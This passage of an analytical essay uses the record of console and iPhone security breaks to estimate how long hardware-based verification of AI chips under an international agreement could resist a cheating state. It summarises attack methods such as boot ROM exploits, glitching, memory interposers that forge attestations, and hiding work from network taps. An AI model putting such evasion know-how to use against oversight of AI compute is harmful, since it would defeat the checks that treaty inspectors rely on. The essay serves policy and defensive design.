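| Mishandled keys | PlayStation 3 | A fresh random number for each signature |
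| Substitution and insiders | Swapped PIN pads, terminals altered before delivery, stolen hacking tools | Guarding the supply chain and the staff |

Of the nine breaks in the first table, four came through boot ROM flaws, two through glitches, one through exposed wires and one through a mishandled key. Nobody has explained the ninth, in which the PlayStation 5's keys got out. Boot ROM flaws are also the easiest to reuse. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the attack on the A12 and A13 finishes in under two seconds once the phone is connected. A glitch usually requires opening the console and soldering.

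None of the eight breaks with a known method required the attacker to open the chip. Three of them, on the first Xbox, the Xbox 360 and the Xbox One, required opening the console's case. Tarnovsky's work with acid and needles shows that a specialist could get inside a security chip by 2010, but the people who broke these devices found easier ways. The holding times therefore mostly reflect how well the makers wrote and protected their start-up code, and give very little information about how long the chips would resist someone determined to take them apart.

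### Is there a trend, and what explains it?

Microsoft's consoles show the clearest improvement, from 6½ months to almost six years to more than twelve. Sony's record is mixed, because the PlayStation 5 lost its root keys after five years while the PlayStation 4's start-up code still holds. Apple's jump from two years to almost eight depends a lot on when two flaws happened to become public. Recent devices can't have long holding times yet. The Switch is less than ten years old, so it could not have matched the Xbox One even if nobody had broken it.

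If better design explains the longer holding times, later breaks should have taken more work, and on Microsoft's consoles they did. Huang needed three weeks of spare time to break the original Xbox, and Gaasedelen needed about two years to break the Xbox One. About one in four glitch attempts worked on the Xbox 360, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 on the Xbox One.

But more defences don't guarantee that a device will hold out longer, because one serious mistake in the wrong place can make the rest useless. Bushing and colleagues compared 14 security features across four consoles. The first Xbox had four of them, the Wii eight, and the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 nine each. The Wii lacked a complete chain of trust because it checked programs when it installed them but not when it ran them. A single repeated number exposed the PlayStation 3's signing key. The Switch came out more than ten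 years after those consoles and was broken in 14 months because its boot ROM failed to check a length.

The explanation that hackers had less motive to break the secure hardware fits the PlayStation 4 best, since they already controlled its kernel. It may also explain part of the delay on the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One, whose makers let owners run some software of their own. It doesn't fit the iPhone, because police forces pay well for access to phones and the A12 and A13 chips still held for years.

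Hackers' own statements about motive are weak evidence. One commenter on Steil's article said he had written a console hack for piracy and added anti-piracy code only to cover himself. The law doesn't explain the pattern either. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, points out that American rules exempt smartphones from the ban on breaking such protections but exempt consoles only for repairing the disc drive. Consoles haven't held out consistently longer than phones, as they should have if fear of the law had kept hackers away.

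Some holding times are certainly too long because attackers kept their finds private. If fail0verflow had the PlayStation 5's root keys in November 2021, secrecy accounts for more than four of that console's five years. If Magnet's claim is true, secrecy accounts for at least 19 months of the A12's time. The Switch's date depended on a leak, because somebody else published the flaw two days before fail0verflow's notice period ended.

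Secrecy is not new. The commenter on Steil's article who had written a hack for piracy also claimed that one of the first Xbox hacks had circulated among pirates before its creators released it as a way to run Linux. Secrecy can explain a trend only if it has grown, and the money now paid for exploits suggests that it has. In the same discussion in 2010, a defender of the hobbyists asked for one good example of a console break with big money behind it, and wondered who would invest without knowing the outcome. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for one iPhone exploit, and companies now develop such tools as a business. Still, no public evidence suggests that anyone broke the Xbox One's boot ROM before Gaasedelen.

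Better design is therefore the best explanation for how long Microsoft's consoles held out, and attackers' weak motive is the best explanation for the PlayStation 4. Flaws found but kept private probably explain most of the PlayStation 5's holding time and some of the iPhones'. Private finds are the hardest explanation to rule out for any device, because the public record looks the same whether a chip is secure or its flaws have been kept secret.

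### Faster breaks in 2026

Hackers have lately been breaking console software faster. At the end of September 2026, the Relapse exploit worked on a PlayStation 5 system version that Sony had released only in July. Previously, according to Hawking, hackers spent months on each new exploit, and owners usually needed an old version to use it. On 20 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* that a video appeared to show another kernel exploit, on the newest version. According to TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026), the exploit's developer has kept it private, and Sony has since released another update.

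*How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) describes a new attack that gets past the console's hypervisor by exploiting delays in its mechanical hard disk. Unlike Bad Update, the attack stays installed.

AI probably caused some of this. Hajhamid used an AI agent to break into the Switch 2's system services in about two weeks. Hawking suspects that AI also helped with the PlayStation 5, but the hackers haven't said whether it did.

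These are all software breaks, so they don't change the first table. AI could shorten boot-level holding times too, especially where hackers have already copied a boot ROM's code and an agent can search it for mistakes. It would help less with a glitch, which still takes a soldered console and perhaps millions of restarts, although Gaasedelen used AI to help prepare his attack.

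## What the record implies for AI chips that a state holds for ten years

Game consoles had to resist tampering by the people who bought them, and some researchers want AI chips to resist tampering by governments. Under an international agreement on AI, a state would keep its AI chips in its own data centres, and hardware in or around the chips would report or limit what they did. The state would employ the engineers and might have a strong reason to cheat.

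### What the hardware would do

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one detailed proposal, called flexHEG for short. In this design, a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor.

Suppose an agreement limits how many calculations a developer may use to train one model. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's calculations and attaches the running totals to any data it sends to another chip, so a developer can't pass off one large training run as several small ones. When training ends, the processor signs a statement that the model stayed under the limit, and the developer doesn't have to reveal anything else about the model.

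The enclosure protects the count and the signing key, and it can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A payment terminal only has to erase its secrets, since an attacker has little use for the rest of it, but an AI chip could still train models after its keys are erased. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore lists ways to destroy the chip as well. Capacitors could discharge into it, millions of microscopic fuses could permanently change its circuits, or a reactive material on its surface could burn it.

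Most proposed agreements do not rely on the chips' security alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven use on-site inspectors, five use tamper-proof cameras and four use mechanisms on the chip. Under the draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a state would have to switch off its AI chips if the available checks could not establish what the chips were doing. Such an agreement could survive a break of the chips' security if the other parties found out about the break.

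### How a state differs from a console owner

Gaasedelen needed about two years to break the Xbox One with equipment a hobbyist could buy. Petrie and Aarne think a state could put hundreds of specialists to work if it cheated on an agreement in secret, and thousands if it broke the agreement openly. A state could also afford the chip-factory equipment that Microsoft did not plan to defend against.

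A state would also have plenty of chips to practise on. The FBI had only one San Bernardino iPhone, but a state with thousands of identical AI chips could take dozens apart and report them as failures. Real failures are common enough to make such reports believable. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta's 54-day training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 Nvidia chips, stopped 466 times, and hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted for comment, points out that a state could also build a copy of the whole inspection system and rehearse on it.

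A state would gain most by keeping a break secret while the other parties went on trusting its chips. For a treaty, the chips' security therefore lasts only until the first private break, even if the first public break comes later.

Updates help less against a state than against console owners. Sony can shut out-of-date consoles out of its online service, which most owners want to keep using. A state could decline to install an update that fixed the vulnerability it was exploiting. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire, so that the chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new one. Each licence specifies the oldest software version allowed. If licences last three months, a state can put off an update for at most three months. But the chip itself checks the licence, so an attacker who already controls that check can keep using the chip without a valid licence.

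The state's main difficulty is the number of chips it needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months. The Bochum team took three weeks to extract a key from one iPhone. At that rate, 100 workbenches would need almost six years to extract the keys from 10,000 chips. A per-device break this slow would be nearly useless for training a large model, while a class break would open all 10,000 chips at once. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden research.

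Inspections are a treaty's big advantage over a console maker. Microsoft could not visit its customers' homes to look for soldered wires, but treaty inspectors could pick chips at random and take them to a laboratory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security rules for AI data centres, calls for periodic checks of critical hardware by X-ray, material analysis and electrical tests. But once the inspectors had left, the state would control the building, the power supply and the staff.

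### The server attacks of 2025

The closest commercial product to treaty hardware is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside a server's processor. It encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. It also signs reports, called attestations, that identify the running program for the customer. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In autumn 2025 researchers published three cheap physical attacks on these TEEs.

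All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They also exploit the same weakness in how the processor encrypts memory:

stored data = E(key, address, data)

The encryption uses no randomness, so until the key changes, the same data at the same address always looks the same in memory. An attacker who can't decrypt anything can still tell when two values written to that address are equal.

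*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used this to steal signing keys. To sign a report, the processor picks a secret number and works through it a few bits at a time, looking up each piece in a table, which has 16 entries if the pieces are four bits long. The attackers recorded each entry's encrypted form as the processor filled the table. They then watched which entries it read back, and each match gave them another piece of the secret number. As in the PlayStation 3 break, that number reveals the private key. The attackers extracted Intel's key from a single signing operation.

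Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters memory instead of just reading it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls "with just a flip of a switch", as its developers told The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or restore old data.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the attackers obtained |
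|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation key, and signing keys from a protected AMD system |

WireTap took 45 minutes to extract its key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail, which also requires control of the operating system's kernel, but a state that runs its own servers already has that. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Treaty designers should be wary of any defence that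 rests on such a cost estimate.

With the stolen key, the attackers could sign reports for machines that had no protection at all. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work on an unprotected graphics chip, by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A state that could do this could send inspectors reports that looked valid while running whatever it liked. It would need to break only one machine to fake reports for many others, unless the inspectors tied each report to a particular chip in a known place.

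Intel told the researchers that no update could change the encryption on processors already sold. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a repair needs new hardware, and that servers in well-guarded data centres are safer because outsiders can't reach them. Under a treaty, however, the attacker would be the state that holds the chips, and the guards would work for that state. The attack also leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven.

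Intel and AMD both say that their products were never meant to stop such attacks, so the three breaks don't prove that a purpose-built enclosure would fail. They do rule out relying on an unmodified cloud security feature in a treaty. They also show how a commercial requirement can weaken a design. Intel's older SGX detected altered and replayed memory, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up some of that protection to raise the limit to a terabyte.

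AI chips are somewhat harder to attack with an interposer, because their main memory sits in the same package as the processor and has no slot. On Blackwell chips, Nvidia's protection also covers several processors and the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), whereas earlier versions covered only one. But in the system tested there, a customer verifies the setup with a TDX report from Intel's processor as well as a report from Nvidia's, and TEE.fail can forge the Intel report. An obvious way for a state laboratory to start would be to open the chip's package or probe the memory inside it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, treats both attacks as outside what the design is supposed to withstand.

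### What AI changes

AI helped Hajhamid with the Switch 2 and Gaasedelen with the Xbox One, but it didn't find a flaw in start-up code in either case. Still, AI agents read code patiently, and patient reading can uncover mistakes like the ones that opened the first Switch (a missing limit on a length) and the iPhone's Secure Enclave (a check that ignored the top digits of a number).

The chip's designers can also use AI to search for flaws, and they can start before the chip is manufactured. A guarantee processor is well suited to this search because its code could be short and its proponents want to publish the design. But the designers have to search the boot ROM with the AI available before manufacture, because its code can't be changed afterward. Attackers can search it again with every new model over the next ten years. If AI keeps improving, a flaw that nobody could find in the year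 of manufacture may take only an afternoon to find by the end of the agreement.

Publishing the design helps only if someone friendly finds a flaw before an attacker does and reports it. Even then, fixing a flaw in the boot ROM requires a new chip. This is a reason to keep unchangeable code to a minimum and to plan for replacing the chips.

### The ten-year calculation

Let h be the yearly rate at which class breaks occur. (For small values, it is roughly the chance of a break in any one year.) If h stays constant, the chance that a design holds for ten years is

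e^(−10h)

The 13 consoles and iPhone chips with known dates were on the market for a total of about 72 years, and nine of them lost their start-up code or keys. That gives a rough value for h of 9 / 72 = 0.125 a year.

| h per year | Average time to a break | Chance of holding ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.7 years | 22% |
| 0.125 | 8 years | 29% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 61% |
| 0.0105 | 95 years | 90% |

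To have a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years without a break, the AI chips would need a break rate about one-twelfth that of consumer devices. The consumer rate counts only public breaks, by attackers who mostly had small budgets.

The rate is unlikely to stay constant, though. Attack methods and AI improve while the silicon stays the same, and a state's motive may grow as the limits begin to hurt. If h changes, the chance becomes e^(−H), where H is h added up over the ten years. Suppose h starts at a very good 0.02 and doubles every three years. Then

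H = 0.02 × (3 / ln 2) × (2^(10/3) − 1) = 0.79

and the chance of holding is 46 percent. It would be 82 percent if h stayed at 0.02. The design would have only an 8 percent chance of breaking in its first three years, but if it was still intact after seven, it would have a 35 percent chance of breaking in the last three.

But badly made designs, such as the first Xbox, tend to break early, so a chip that has survived five years of serious attack is probably one of the better ones. Thirteen devices are too few to tell whether this effect is stronger than the opposite one.

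### Replacing chips and adding layers

Nobody has to keep the same chips for ten years. If h is constant and each new generation is as easy to break as the last, replacement doesn't change the chance of at least one break during the decade, which stays at 71 percent. What it limits is how long the state can use the break. A second, independent safeguard helps in a different way, because the state must then defeat both. The table gives the average time, out of ten years, during which a state could cheat if nobody ever noticed a break. It uses h = 0.125 for each safeguard:

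| Replacement | One safeguard | Two independent safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Every five years | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| Every two and a half years | 1.4 years | 3 months |

If the rate rises with the age of a design, replacing chips with new designs also makes breaks rarer. In the example where h starts at 0.02 and doubles every three years, introducing a new design every two and a half years would raise the chance of a decade without a break from 46 to 76 percent. That assumes each new design starts again at 0.02, which is optimistic if AI drives the increase.

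Replacement on this schedule is close to what already happens. Petrie and Aarne cite figures from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. But old chips would still run models, so a treaty would have to ensure that they were destroyed. Otherwise they could stay in use, as payment terminals often do after their approval expires. The new design must also differ enough from the old one to avoid inheriting its flaws. Apple carried one boot ROM flaw through seven generations of chips, from the A5 to the A11.

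More layers help quickly on paper. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ones: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had the 29 percent chance of a consumer chip, the chance that at least one would last the decade is

1 − 0.71⁶ = 87 percent.

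Nobody knows the right figure for a whistleblower programme, but the assumption that the layers fail independently is more doubtful. If there is even a 10 percent chance that something, such as a corrupt inspectorate, defeats every layer at once, the result falls to 78 percent, and adding more layers could not raise it above 90 percent.

### Enclosures meant to stop a state

The argument for a tamper-responsive enclosure is strongest when a state openly leaves the agreement and keeps its chips. An inspector's report won't stop that state, but if a chip destroys itself when somebody opens the enclosure, the state loses the hardware it wanted to keep. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for tamper response wherever an agreement has to guarantee how chips will behave in future.

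Designers have existing products to build on. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices for storing keys had the US government's highest rating for physical security. None was publicly known to have been broken, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still concede that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". They don't know how much each further device would cost the attacker, which is the most important figure when a state needs to compromise thousands.

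AI chips are also hard to seal in a secure enclosure. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's wall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work for this reason. Technicians could not open the enclosure for repairs. Designers could put spare chips inside, but a larger enclosure gives an attacker more surface to work on and more chips if the attack succeeds. A false alarm from a tamper sensor would destroy expensive hardware.

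Petrie and Aarne estimate that a simpler tamper-evident enclosure, which could go around existing hardware, would take one to three years. A full system could follow in two to four years if it fits current chips easily. If manufacturers have to build it into new chips, they expect those chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI work. None of these estimates is for an enclosure that has been shown to stop a state.

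### Tamper evidence with inspectors

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that tampering with a chip needs to leave traces but does not have to be impossible. A state can take one chip apart, but doing the same to thousands would cost too much. He compares this standard with nuclear inspections, which look for evidence of cheating rather than try to make it physically impossible.

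Random sampling makes the argument stronger than it may sound. If a state has altered a share f of its chips, and an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability q, then the chance of catching at least one in n inspections is about

1 − (1 − f·q)ⁿ

Suppose the state has altered 1,000 chips out of 10,000, and inspectors examine 50. If they always recognise tampering, they have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If they recognise it only one time in ten, the chance is about 40 percent. Even that may deter a government with a lot to lose, which would be tempted only if the gain from cheating exceeded the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

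Sampling is a good defence against per-device breaks, but the history of consoles and phones suggests that it could fail against a class break made in software. Ansari is right that laboratory attacks on single chips don't scale, but an attacker may need only one chip in the laboratory. The attacker can extract its start-up code, find a mistake in it and then attack every other chip through a cable, as hackers did with the Switch. Such an attack leaves nothing for an X-ray to find, so q in the formula is zero and inspectors have no chance of catching anyone, however many chips they examine.

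Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the greater danger, because a hidden change at the factory would be in every chip from the start. The inspectors' tools also have gaps. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers have reportedly defeated some older seals, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that cameras of the grade used in nuclear inspections are not commercially available.

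Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that the on-chip parts of such a system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work begun in 2026 would then finish between 2031 and 2034. Governments could insist on such features because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, but he thinks that concentration may end between 2032 and 2036.

### Systems that do not trust the chip

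The draft *System overview* starts from the view that two rival states will never trust the same complex chip. It notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

The draft instead proposes taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the other side, while the inspected state keeps the data. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random. The state must feed the matching data into a sealed-off room in its own data centre, where each side has its own computers. The computers repeat the recorded work and check that it gives the same result and breaks no rules. Only the verdict leaves the room, and only if both sides' computers agree. Both sides have to trust only simple optical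 equipment, such as a fused glass fibre that splits a beam of light in two.

This design removes the target that most attackers in the console and phone cases were after. The AI chip holds no key that could be used to authenticate it, so a state gains nothing by breaking it. To cheat, the state would have to produce false records that still gave the right answer when the other side's computers repeated the work.

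The state could also try to keep the forbidden work away from the taps, and that is the main weakness. The system relies on securing the building rather than the chip, so somebody has to watch the cables, doors and people around the clock. The taps would also spend years on the premises of a state that wants to defeat them. The draft says guards and cameras are necessary because tamper-proofing against a very capable opponent is "unlikely to be solved in the near future". A mismatch would also be hard to interpret, since a state could blame it on a software fault, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one.

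The draft's design goal is a system that could go into existing data centres within weeks or months, using parts already on the market, but nobody has yet built and tested such a system as a whole. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect a determined state to get around chips, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress, and they give no date for that. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new hardware, though their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.
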